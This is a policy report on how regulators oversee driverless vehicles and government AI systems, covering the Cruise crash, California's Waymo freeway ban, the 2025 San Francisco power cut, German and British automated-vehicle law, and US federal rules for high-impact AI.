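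The police notice is the most useful addition because its evidence comes from outside the company. The DMV describes it as a way for police to cite companies for moving violations, although the section of the rules that creates it sets no fine. An officer who stops a car leaves the notice inside, and the company has to pass it on to the DMV. If there is no traffic stop, the officer sends copies to the DMV and the company. The second procedure is safer for a regulator because the notice reaches it even if the company is slow or careless.

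### The Cruise crash

On 10 August 2023 the CPUC authorised Waymo and Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, to sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA), which runs the city's buses and manages its streets, challenged the approval of Waymo. The CPUC had said it was "concerned about potential risks, known and unknown", from the growing number of driverless cars, but had set no conditions to measure or reduce those risks. The legal challenge did not overturn the approval.

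On 2 October 2023, less than eight weeks after the vote, a Cruise car struck a pedestrian, dragged them and pinned them until emergency responders arrived. The SFCTA calls this the most serious incident involving an automated vehicle in the city. Cruise lost its permits for driverless testing and deployment later that year and has since stopped operating.

The city had warned the CPUC about the lack of conditions, but conditions would not necessarily have prevented the crash. Limits on fleet size or hours would have reduced the opportunities for such a crash without correcting the software's failure to recognize that a person was under the car.

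The crash also shows why the length of a recording matters. The car dragged the pedestrian after the impact, so a video that stopped at the impact would have left out the dragging. A regulator that sees only the footage a company selects can misjudge a crash like this even when the footage is genuine.

The 2026 rules deal with part of this problem. A deployed car must have a separate recorder that stores its sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision in a read-only format, and the company must keep the data for three years. The DMV can demand that data along with the speeds, the braking and steering commands and the camera footage. But the minimum recording covers only the time before the impact. After a crash like Cruise's, the DMV would have to use its broader powers to request the later data, which the company may not have kept. A better minimum would run until the car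 had finally stopped and someone had switched off the driving system.

The DMV can suspend a permit immediately if a company has misrepresented information about the safety of its driving system. It can also suspend a permit after 30 days' written notice if the company or its contractor has submitted any incorrect or misleading information. Both powers are useful deterrents, but the DMV first has to discover that the information is wrong. It can seldom do that from the company's own data, so it needs police reports, emergency responders' accounts or footage from other people's cameras. Washington's rail commission is better placed to find errors because it can examine most of WMATA's internal systems itself.

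### Waymo and the freeways

Waymo started driving on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. The following spring, its cars began driving into freeway sections that road crews had closed.

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April and May | Waymo cars enter construction zones in 13 cases in Phoenix and San Francisco |
| 18 May | The DMV later cites incidents on this day as similar to those of November |
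| By 22 May | Waymo suspends freeway service |
| June | Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 cars |
| 29 July | Freeway service is restarting |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a construction closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass police who are slowing traffic |
| 11 November | The DMV bars driverless Waymo cars from all California freeways |
| 17 November | The DMV's order becomes public |

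Waymo made the first halt itself, taking its cars off freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami and saying that its software had to get better at handling construction zones, SFist (2026) reported. A day earlier, it had suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather, after some of its cars drove into flooded areas.

The June recall was for a software fix, and the federal safety agency cited the 13 cases, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026). The recall covered nearly 4,000 cars, according to the title of eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. By the end of July, Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that service was resuming.

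On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco came up behind California Highway Patrol vehicles conducting a traffic break, in which police drive slowly across the lanes to hold back traffic. Video showed the Waymo trying to pass them and an officer swerving in front of it to slow it down, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

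Five days later the DMV restricted Waymo's permits to bar driverless driving on freeways. DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman called that driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of the cars' "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The order applies to both the deployment and driverless testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo could still test on freeways with a trained person at the wheel, and its driverless service on ordinary streets continued.

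Waymo pointed out that nobody had been hurt and no car had hit anything in the construction zones. Regulators in the other cases mostly acted after a collision or a derailment, so the DMV acted unusually early. In one sense it was still late, because it already knew about the incidents of 18 May. Groveman told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), that the November incidents had followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions". It is unclear from the statement whether the DMV imposed those restrictions or Waymo adopted them.

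The three Waymo cars that entered the same closure run on the same software, so they could all have made an identical mistake at a closure that any attentive person would have understood. Badly placed cones or signs could also explain it, and would be the most likely explanation if three human drivers had done the same. An investigator would need to see both the cars' logs and the road crew's layout to find the cause. Whatever the explanation, the June fix had not made the cars reliable at every closure. A software recall reaches the whole fleet quickly, but the regulator still needs a way to check that the fix works before the cars go back to the same roads.

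The 2026 rules let the DMV restrict a company immediately, without the usual 30 days' notice, when it finds an imminent hazard. The company has five days to ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request, and the restriction stays in force in the meantime. The DMV's director or another DMV official hears the case, so the agency that issued the order is the first to review it. To have the restriction lifted, the company submits data showing that it has corrected the problem. According to Potter, Waymo has to show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV had not given a timetable by 18 November.

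Regulators can use a restriction like this more easily than a suspension. The DMV can limit fleet size, roads, hours or weather, or require a person in the car, while the rest of the service continues. Sweden's transport agency withdrew the whole permit for Gothenburg's line 169 after the tram collision, but that trial had one bus on one route, so the agency had little it could restrict instead. Waymo's freeway driving was only one part of a large service, so the DMV could remove it while the cars kept carrying passengers on city streets.

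### Six days without an announcement

According to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, the restriction took effect on 11 November, but the DMV did not announce it until 17 November, by email. By then, video of the car at the traffic break had circulated widely.

The delay did not affect the safety of road crews in California, since the driverless cars had already left the freeways. It mattered more in other states. Waymo had been driving on freeways in five areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Unless Waymo or the DMV told them privately, officials in Arizona, Florida and Texas could not have known that California had declared the company's freeway driving an imminent hazard.

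Waymo paused freeway service in all those areas "to evaluate our performance", although the DMV's authority ends at the state line. The decision was responsible and probably prudent, because a crash in a Phoenix construction zone that week would have been hard to defend. But a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses. Waymo had ended its May pause, and within about three months its cars again drove into a closed construction zone.

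Waymo described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents" and has cited its overall record, which by its own figures includes 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. A fleet with an excellent average record can still be dangerous in one particular setting. In a freeway closure, crews are on foot in lanes they expect to be empty. Construction zones make up such a small share of Waymo's miles that its average record is almost no evidence of how safely its vehicles drive there.

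### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights on ordinary city streets, where the city had more at stake than the state did. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross and wait for the answer. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began returning some cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests began to arrive much faster than usual and the answers took longer. Some cars waited at intersections, adding to the congestion. At about 5.55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park its cars or return them to the depot.

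These details come from Waymo's written answers to questions from the CPUC (Waymo, 2026). Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, roughly two per car. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, so staff had to retrieve cars in fewer than 64 cases. Waymo cautioned that the total includes stops caused by ordinary traffic and other drivers' behaviour as well as by dark signals.

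The CPUC asked how long the stoppages lasted before anyone took corrective action. Waymo described the timing of its response as a whole but gave no durations for the stops, so a car that blocked a junction for two minutes can't be distinguished from one that blocked it for 40. When the CPUC asked about the effect on police and fire crews, Waymo replied that it could not speculate, though it knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand. The city would know more about the effect on its crews, but it would have had to match its dispatch records against the position of each stopped car, which only Waymo had.

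Even the number of stops became public because Waymo chose to disclose it. At a hearing on 9 January 2026, the company had claimed that its stoppage data was confidential. Three weeks later it released the figures for this one event but maintained its claim over similar data in its quarterly reports.

Each car behaved cautiously, and one car waiting for help at a dark junction is only a nuisance. Problems arose because hundreds of cars requested help from the same group of people at once. Testing individual vehicles would not reveal this weakness, but a question about staffing might have. A regulator could ask a company how many cars its assistants can handle if the signals fail across a whole district, and ask to see the exercise that supports the answer. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in such requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that its cars need less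 confirmation there.

Since July 2026, DMV rules have let local emergency officials declare a temporary zone that automated vehicles must leave and may not enter. The company must direct its fleet accordingly within two minutes of receiving the message. The city lacked this authority during the power cut. An order at 2 p.m., when the cars were still handling the outage, could have emptied the area before the requests piled up. At 5.30 p.m. the cars inside the zone could not have left quickly, because they would still have had to cross the dark junctions where they were waiting. The authority covers only emergencies, so the city cannot use it against cars that block a bus lane on a normal day.

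California's insurance requirement does not cover costs like these either. A company must show that it can pay court judgments for deaths, injuries and property damage from collisions, but not for the delay to a bus stuck behind a stationary robotaxi or the time a fire crew spends moving the car.

### San Francisco's missing data

San Francisco cannot calculate the collision rate of the robotaxis on its streets from public data, because the mileage they have driven there is not public. Federal data lists 681 collisions involving automated vehicles in the city between July 2021 and May 2025. That would be about one collision every 15,000 miles if the cars had driven 10 million miles, or one every 147,000 miles if they had driven 100 million.

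The CPUC began collecting more detailed reports in January 2025, but the companies asked to keep them confidential, and the first versions were heavily redacted. According to the SFCTA, the CPUC had not ruled on the companies' confidentiality claims and had listed some as "under review" for more than three years. Waymo, by then the only company selling driverless rides in San Francisco, also stopped publishing its local trip numbers in 2025. The CPUC had also repeatedly ruled that data from ride-hailing companies should be public, but had released only one year of it.

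Companies have good reasons to withhold some records. Trip data can show where a passenger lives, and competitors can use fleet totals to judge how the business is doing. Neither reason applies to the number of long stops or collisions per 1,000 miles in each district. The DMV's new rules will provide some of this information by requiring companies to report miles and stuck vehicles to the DMV each quarter, but companies have no duty to send those figures to cities.

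### The county's alternative

The SFCTA's report proposes a permit system that loosens restrictions on a company over five stages, from testing with a safety driver to full commercial service without one. A panel of experts in automation and road safety advised on it. At each stage the regulator limits the number of cars, hours, area, top speed, types of road and weather. To move up, a company has to drive a set number of miles while meeting standards for collisions, obstruction of first responders, unplanned stops, disengagements (when the automated system stops driving) and vehicles that staff have to retrieve. A company that falls short can receive provisional status or go back a stage.

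The proposal concentrates on managing risk by limiting how many people a faulty system can harm, and leaves statistical proof of safety for later. This order is sensible because proving that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes very many miles, as NAVI's record showed, while keeping a new fleet small and slow reduces harm from the first day.

The numerical standards are placeholders. The SFCTA tested the system on an invented company with synthetic data because the real data was inadequate, which illustrates the city's complaint. The test is weak evidence for the proposal, since a standard that works on invented numbers may be far too strict or too lax for a real fleet.

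The framework would have suited the power cut, which produced unplanned stops, retrievals and interference with first responders. It might have missed the construction zones, because a car that drives into a closed lane and out again may not collide, stop or need retrieving. To act on those cases, a regulator would have had to use the discretion that the framework also recommends. The DMV's list of possible restrictions now resembles the SFCTA's list of limits, but the DMV applies them when something goes wrong, whereas the SFCTA would impose them from the start and lift them as the record improves.

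Under the proposal, local governments would receive operating data and have a chance to comment on how to reduce risks. A regulator would make the decision, and cities would have no veto.

### School buses in Austin

Waymo's cars in Austin, Texas, have failed to yield to school buses, and local officials and federal safety regulators have taken an interest, according to Claims Journal. eWeek reports that the company has had to pull cars from the road because of the problem.

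A school district can check for this fault without the company's help. A camera on a school bus records every car that passes while the bus is stopped with its lights flashing, so the district could count and date violations and see whether they continue after a software update. Few other faults are so easy to observe from outside. The district has no power to stop the cars, though, so it would have to persuade the company, or a state or federal regulator, to act.

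A driverless fleet is also easier to adjust than human traffic. No city could ask every driver in Austin to avoid particular streets during the hour when children board the buses, but Waymo could in principle keep its cars off them, though this would slow some trips.

### The case for state control

The freeway order is a good argument for keeping these powers at state level. US Route 101 runs through many cities, and the closure near Burlingame was outside San Francisco. One DMV order covered every freeway in California on the same day. If each city had needed to act separately, the cars might have left the freeway in one city and rejoined it in the next.

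By 2025, Waymo's service area extended from San Francisco into parts of San Mateo, Santa Clara and Los Angeles counties, and the company planned to operate in more than 20 cities by the end of 2026. Different limits in each city would be expensive to follow and could make the cars' behaviour less predictable. Few cities could afford the specialists needed to judge a safety case, while the DMV can hire outside experts once for the whole state.

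Waymo goes further and argues against duplication between the two state agencies. In its January 2026 answers, it told the CPUC that companies need not disclose their operating areas again because the DMV already publishes them, and that the DMV and federal regulators already oversee the safety of new vehicles. It wanted CPUC staff to be able to restore a suspended permit once the DMV had restored its own, with the commissioners voting only in unusual cases. It also saw no need for new CPUC rules because of the power cut. It did support rules for taxi services that run at Level 2, including a ban on calling them "driverless" or "robotaxi". Those rules would mainly burden its competitors.

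The argument about duplication is reasonable for vehicle safety, where a second agency examining the same brakes would add little, but it is weaker for reinstating a permit. The DMV judges whether a car can drive safely, while the CPUC is responsible for passengers, and a company that has corrected its software may still have treated its passengers badly.

None of these arguments justifies withholding data from cities. Giving a city the stop records for its own streets would not let it set technical standards or interrupt a statewide service. The city could tell the DMV which intersections cause trouble, and the DMV could compare that evidence with the company's account. The DMV has accepted part of this reasoning, since its rules let it open an inquiry based on a credible report from a local agency or the public, or on material published online.

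Covington suggests that federal law may override some of the DMV's design requirements, such as a two-way voice link for emergency responders and a light that shows when the driving system is on. The Teamsters union in California has promised to challenge the DMV's rules in court, and leading state and federal politicians have promised to overturn them.

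## Statutes that name the responsible party in Germany and Great Britain

German and British statutes partly specify who has to do what when a transit authority buys a bus from one company, software from another and a control room from a third. California's rule that the company holding the permit answers for its driverless cars leaves this open. German law gives separate duties to the vehicle's keeper, a human supervisor and the manufacturer. British law provides for one company that answers for how the vehicle drives and another that oversees its journeys, and it lets some local authorities refuse a passenger service.

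### The German keeper

Germany's Act on Autonomous Driving took effect on 28 July 2021, according to *Special Newsletter Autonomous Driving*, a summary by the law firm Luther. The act added sections 1d to 1l to the Road Traffic Act, which allow Level 4 vehicles to run without a driver in approved operating areas. An implementing ordinance, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), sets out the details.

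The keeper (*Halter*) is whoever runs a vehicle at their own expense and decides how to use it. For a city bus this is normally the transport company, even if it leases the bus. The keeper has the most day-to-day work, much like Osaka Metro in Japan, which held its own permits.

Every day before service, the keeper's staff must test-drive the bus and then check its brakes, steering, lights, tyres, chassis, sensors and safety electronics. Every 90 days they must inspect the whole vehicle according to the manufacturer's manual, and every six months it needs the official roadworthiness test. The people responsible must be master mechanics, or engineers or technicians with at least three years' experience with vehicles, and must have completed the manufacturer's training.

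Checks like these find worn brakes and dirty sensors, but they would not have found the software flaw in the Hachioji bus. The ordinance also makes the keeper delete its maintenance reports after six months, so the keeper could easily miss a slow trend like Washington's wheel defects.

Section 1g of the Road Traffic Act lists the data that the keeper must store, including the vehicle's position, speed and acceleration, the times when the autonomous function was on, the software version and system faults, the weather, the quality of the radio link, and commands sent from outside. Like the European Commission's list, it leaves out camera images. The keeper must store the data whenever the supervisor intervenes, after accidents and near misses, when the bus swerves or changes lane unexpectedly, and when operation is disrupted. Including near misses is valuable because an operator that records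 only crashes learns about problems too late.

The keeper must hand the data over on request to the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), the federal motor transport authority, and to the state authority that approved the operating area. Because a keeper can store only what the vehicle records, the final changes to the law (Bundesrat, 2021) also required the manufacturer to equip the vehicle so that the keeper can store the data.

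The ordinance allows only the two authorities to use the stored data, and only to check that the keeper and manufacturer are meeting their obligations. Read literally, this rule would stop a transport company from studying its own records. That can hardly be the intention, since the ordinance also calls for the supervisor to investigate some stops using the stored driving data.

### The technical supervisor

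The law replaces the driver with a "technical supervision" (*Technische Aufsicht*), which despite its name is a natural person. This supervisor can deactivate the vehicle and approve a manoeuvre, but does not steer. Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service, sets out what the vehicle must be able to do:

1. When the bus reaches the limits of its abilities or develops a fault, it puts itself into a "minimal-risk condition", stopping in the safest place it can with its hazard lights on.
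2. It proposes possible manoeuvres to the supervisor and sends the data needed to judge them.
3. The supervisor approves a manoeuvre or specifies another.
4. The bus checks the supervisor's manoeuvre and refuses it if it would endanger people.

Passengers can also deactivate the autonomous function, and the bus must stop by itself if it loses its radio link to the supervisor.

Simmons & Simmons' *New German draft law on autonomous driving* explains that the supervisor does not have to watch the bus all the time. One person can therefore supervise several buses, which is much of the economic case for removing drivers. The weakness is that the supervisor depends on the bus to report its own problems. The Hachioji bus would have reported nothing, because its software had not detected the error.

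The supervisor must have a degree or technician's qualification in a field such as mechanical or electrical engineering, the right driving licence and training from the manufacturer. Assistants need only three years' experience in transport, plus yearly training that ends with a practical test on simulated breakdowns. According to a 2024 Fraunhofer study cited by the research service, companies consider the required qualifications too high. An engineering degree helps in working out why a bus stopped but much less in calming its passengers, a task the ordinance already lets companies give to assistants.

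German courts presume that a driver was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise, whereas someone suing the supervisor has to prove negligence. This gives the supervisor some protection against becoming what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, at least in civil court.

### The manufacturer and the two approvals

The manufacturer applies to the KBA for an operating licence for the vehicle. It must analyse the hazards, describe its safety and cybersecurity measures and supply a catalogue of test scenarios. The tests must be able to show that the vehicle is safer than one with a human driver. When it delivers the bus, the manufacturer must give the keeper the operating manual and the safety and cybersecurity documents. The KBA can demand access to the software and algorithms, but the ordinance gives the keeper no such right.

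The KBA must approve any later change to the vehicle before anyone uses it. Germany's association of transport companies, the VDV, objects that an update to improve comfort should not trigger a new assessment of the whole system. The objection is reasonable if someone can reliably tell which updates affect safety. But nobody noticed the effect of the software change behind Hong Kong's signalling collision until the trains hit each other.

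The licence covers only the vehicle, so the operating area needs separate approval. The keeper maps the area and describes how it will use the vehicle there, and an authority of the federal state decides whether to approve it. Under the ordinance, the authority must approve the area if the vehicle can handle it, the roads meet the vehicle's technical needs, the keeper has the required staff and equipment, and the service will not create significantly more danger than ordinary local traffic. If the authority is not itself the municipality, it must consult the municipality but does not need its consent. The authority can also ban the keeper from carrying passengers at first.

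| Decision | Who makes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the vehicle's licence | KBA | While it investigates a well-founded suspicion |
| Revoke the licence | KBA | If, for example, it cannot rule out danger to life or limb |
| Suspend the operating area | State authority | While the roads temporarily fail to meet the vehicle's needs |
| Revoke the operating area | State authority | If, for example, the supervisor can no longer deactivate the bus |

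A state authority's power of temporary suspension covers only the roads, so the authority cannot use it when it suspects a software fault. It can add conditions to its approval at any time, but the KBA is better placed to act because suspending a licence stops every vehicle that depends on it, in every city.

### Hamburg's Hochbahn

Hamburg's city-owned transport company, Hochbahn, leads ALIKE, a research project with Volkswagen's subsidiary Moia, the manufacturer Holon, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the city's transport authority (MOIA, 2026). In July 2026, Moia began offering free rides in its own vans with safety operators on board (Popa, 2026, *Volkswagen enters the robotaxi race with a shared shuttle service in Hamburg*). Hochbahn's vehicle is a shuttle for up to 15 passengers made by Holon, which Jacksonville paid in advance for its next fleet.

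The Holon shuttle was still in trials in 2026. Hochbahn says its trial permit expires at the end of 2026, with an option to extend. In early December, Radio Hamburg's *Tests zum autonomen Fahren in Hamburg werden ausgeweitet* reported that Hochbahn and Moia had announced further steps in a trial that should already have ended. Hinkelmann's *Hamburger U-Bahn fährt erstmals automatisch durch die Innenstadt* reported that passengers on the city's public transport network were still waiting to ride the automated buses.

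Under a trial permit, the KBA can waive many of the ordinary rules, but a supervisor must constantly monitor the vehicle on site. In regular service, a transport company like Hochbahn would become the keeper, choose the operating area, employ or appoint the supervisor, store the data and insure the bus. The research service reports that by late April 2026 the KBA had approved about 250 test vehicles but had not granted an operating licence to any Level 4 vehicle. About 15 automated bus and shuttle projects were running in German public transport, all as trials.

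Hamburg has a conflict of interest much like that of Singapore's Land Transport Authority. It is both a city and a federal state, so a body of the government that owns Hochbahn would approve its operating area. The KBA is an outside check on the vehicle, but not on the choice of streets.

Nahverkehr Hamburg's *Treffen mit Robotaxi-Anbietern* reported that Hamburg's transport authority was due to meet eight robotaxi companies on 4 November 2026 to discuss conditions for operating in the city. Hamburg has more influence than San Francisco because it decides where the vehicles may operate. But it must approve any area that meets the ordinance's conditions, so it could not use this power to keep out a safe fleet just because it competed with Hochbahn. Companies that carry paying passengers also need a licence under passenger transport law.

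### Britain's two responsible companies

Great Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the government authorise a vehicle that can drive itself safely and legally without a person watching it in order to intervene. Authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each one needs an authorised self-driving entity, a company with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet these requirements. This will probably be the vehicle manufacturer or the software developer. The company must have good repute and sound finances. If a supplier like Oxa, which supplies Jacksonville, left the business, the authorisation would be in doubt unless another company took over the role.

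Some journeys have no "user in charge", meaning nobody in the vehicle who could take over. For these, the Act provides for licensed operators with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. A bus company could hold the licence itself or hire a company that has one. Germany requires a named person with an engineering qualification, while Britain makes an organisation responsible and leaves most of the detail to regulations.

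The Act makes it a crime for either company to withhold safety information or give false safety information in certain circumstances. California's DMV can suspend a permit for misrepresentation, but a company that is leaving the business has little reason to fear that.

The Act also creates inspectors who investigate automated vehicle incidents to reduce risk, not to assign blame. Unlike Japan's investigation committee, they have legal powers to collect evidence.

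Only part of this was in force by late 2026. Part 5, on passenger permits, took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). That change did not cover the inspectors, and some provisions of Part 1, on authorised entities and licensed operators, still had no start date in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* as published online. Britain could therefore permit a passenger service before it had the full system for authorising the vehicles.

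### The consent rule

A permit under Part 5 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* exempts an automated service from taxi, private hire and bus legislation, which was written for vehicles with drivers. If the service resembles a taxi or private hire car, the government cannot grant the permit unless the local taxi-licensing authorities agree. If it resembles a bus in an area where a public body franchises the buses, that body must agree. In London, Transport for London gives or refuses consent in both cases.

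This gives a transport authority a veto, which San Francisco never had over Waymo and a German municipality does not have over an operating area. The authority can ask for incident reports and data about stopped vehicles before it consents, when the applicant has most reason to provide them. However, much of England outside London has no bus franchising, so an authority there has no equivalent say over a driverless bus line.

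The veto also applies before the permit is granted, not after something goes wrong. Under the draft regulations summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport and Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles closed consultation*, the Secretary of State can change, suspend or withdraw a permit, for example if the company breaks a condition. A permit can last up to five years, but the first pilots will get about 12 to 18 months, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport published government response to consultation on automated passenger services* (2026). The short pilots matter to local authorities because a company that wants to continue will soon have to apply again.

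### A bus across the junction

Suppose a driverless bus stops across a junction because of a software fault, and a motorcyclist rides into its side. The table shows how each law would apply once it was fully in force and the bus had its approvals.

| | Germany | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Who must notice? | The bus must report the fault, and the supervisor must respond | The licensed operator |
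| Who keeps the record? | The keeper | The companies that the regulations and licence conditions name |
| Who can order it off the road? | The supervisor or keeper for this bus, the KBA for its type | The operator for this bus, the Secretary of State for its type |
| Who pays first? | The keeper's insurer | The vehicle's insurer, or the owner if it is a public body exempt from compulsory insurance |

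The German answer to the first question works only if the bus detects its own fault. If the software misclassifies a fault as waiting for a gap in traffic, it may send no alert, and the supervisor may first hear of the problem from a passenger. A keeper can reduce this risk with an alarm that uses only the bus's position and sounds whenever the bus has stood still for a minute away from a stop. The British operator has a broader duty to detect problems, so it would find it harder to defend itself by saying that the bus had sent no alert.

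The bus has already stopped, so deactivating it does not help, and somebody has to move it. The German supervisor can approve a manoeuvre, but if the bus cannot carry it out, a person must drive it from a seat or with a hand-held control. The ordinance limits hand-held control to walking pace and a distance of six metres. A separate 2025 ordinance allows remote driving, so a company with that permission might not need to send anyone. Because the bus is endangering traffic, the law requires the keeper's side to clear it immediately and investigate afterwards.

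The technology association Bitkom, in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), wants a practical reading of "immediately" that matches the rules for ordinary vehicles. The driver of an ordinary bus can put out a warning triangle and direct passengers to safety during a long wait for a tow truck, but an autonomous bus may have nobody on board to do this. Its keeper therefore needs staff who can reach any junction on the line quickly, which limits how many driver jobs it can cut.

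After a vehicle develops a fault, the supervisor must have it driven manually until the fault is permanently fixed. This duty covers only the bus that stopped, not others with the same software. The keeper can withdraw the others at once, and the KBA can suspend the licence while it investigates. In Britain, the Secretary of State can suspend an authorisation without the usual procedure if the matter is too urgent for it, under Schedule 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.

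In Germany the motorcyclist can claim directly from the keeper's insurer without proving fault. The keeper is liable for up to €10 million for personal injury, twice the usual limit, and a software fault does not count as force majeure. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, but the research service warns that such claims often fail because software faults are hard to prove and access to system data is limited. New European rules that treat software as a product should make proof easier, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt them.

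Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays the victim first and then pursues whoever was at fault. The Act's insurance rule applies only to vehicles that the government recognises as self-driving, so an accident during a pilot before that recognition would fall under ordinary motor insurance. Insurers in Germany and Britain do not normally pay for delays to an ambulance or to other buses stuck behind the vehicle.

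### Supervising software that someone else wrote

A small operator could object that these laws make it responsible for something it cannot understand. A town with four driverless buses has no software engineers and, unlike the KBA, cannot demand to see the code. In Germany the supervisor learns about the bus from its manufacturer, and the ordinance does not prohibit the keeper from appointing someone who works for the manufacturer, which would then be supervising its own product in the town's name. Even Vy, a much larger operator, had to ask Adastec whether its Gothenburg bus was safe to run.

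An operator does not have to understand the software to refuse to run it. It needs only to recognise that a stop, a swerve or a brake failure has no satisfactory explanation, and keep the buses in the depot until there is one. Osaka Metro did this with its electric buses. Strict liability makes refusal more likely, because a keeper that will pay for the next accident, at least through its insurance premiums, has a reason to insist on an explanation.

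## Government agencies running vendors' AI systems

When an agency buys AI to detect benefit fraud or track cars by their number plates, failures are harder to notice than a bus stopped across a junction. Recent American and European rules require agencies to monitor such systems and, in some cases, to stop using them. The cases of Evanston, Illinois, and the state of Michigan show how hard it can be to monitor these systems and to stop using them.

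### The duty to monitor and to stop

On 3 April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how federal agencies are managed, issued two memoranda on AI. The first, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), replaced a Biden-era memorandum but kept much of its content, including testing and monitoring, according to Brookings.

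The strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. OMB presumes that some uses are high-impact, including detecting fraud in government services, tracking private vehicles for law enforcement, screening job applicants and controlling the movement of vehicles that could seriously injure people. A federal agency running an automated shuttle could be covered, but Jacksonville's transit authority is not, because the memorandum binds only federal agencies.

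Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. The signature partly solves Bovens's problem of many hands, since it identifies at least one person to question. If the agency cannot see the vendor's code or model, it must test from outside, for example by sending queries and examining the answers.

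Once the system is running, the agency must keep testing it, have people review it periodically and look for changes in the system or its data. It must also train the staff who use it, give people a way to appeal where appropriate and, when practicable, have a fail-safe.

An agency must safely discontinue any high-impact use that does not follow these practices. It must also have a plan to suspend a system that performs badly, and must give up a system whose risks it cannot adequately reduce. There are two ways to avoid the minimum practices:

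- A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer approves it. People should be able to opt out where possible.
- The chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase risk overall or unacceptably obstruct critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary.

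The agency applies all of these requirements to itself. OMB can ask for evidence, but the reviewer works for the agency, and the memorandum gives the public no enforceable rights. No outside body can order an AI system shut off the way Washington's rail commission can order a train out of service. The memorandum also excludes AI used in national security systems.

### Compliance in 2026

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the required risk management practices in place or stop using the AI tools. Reporters contacted 28 agencies for the FedScoop article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not comply. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed the compliance entries for 90 high-impact tools in use, including some that help review colonoscopies, and retired four others or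 moved them back to development. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had not posted updates.

Other agencies removed the high-impact label. The Department of Energy removed it from two uses, including Microsoft's Copilot office assistant, and the Environmental Protection Agency removed it from a records management system. Some of these changes may be correct, since an office assistant doesn't fit the category well. But the safeguards apply only to uses with the label, and the agency that would have to carry them out also decides which uses are labeled high-impact.

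Agencies classed 110 AI uses as presumed high-impact but not actually high-impact, often because the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said it would be much easier to ask whether the AI was part of the decision-making process at all.

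In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, told departments that AI used to evaluate job applicants was generally not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), OPM reasoned that an official who independently reviews the data and the logic provides the justification for the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that a tool that summarises candidates and recommends some of them will still strongly influence who gets the job. The disagreement is about what reviewers do, since an official who reads only the summaries instead of every application has mostly approved the software's decision.

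The public can follow some of this in the inventory of AI uses that agencies must publish each year. The 2025 edition lists 3,611 uses, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts 445 high-impact uses among them, of which only 16 are listed as having an established way to appeal. For each safeguard, about seven in ten of the high-impact entries are blank. A blank does not prove that the agency did nothing, because some agencies filed months before the deadline and many of the uses were still in development. But a person wrongly flagged by one of these systems could not tell from the inventory whether anyone was checking it.

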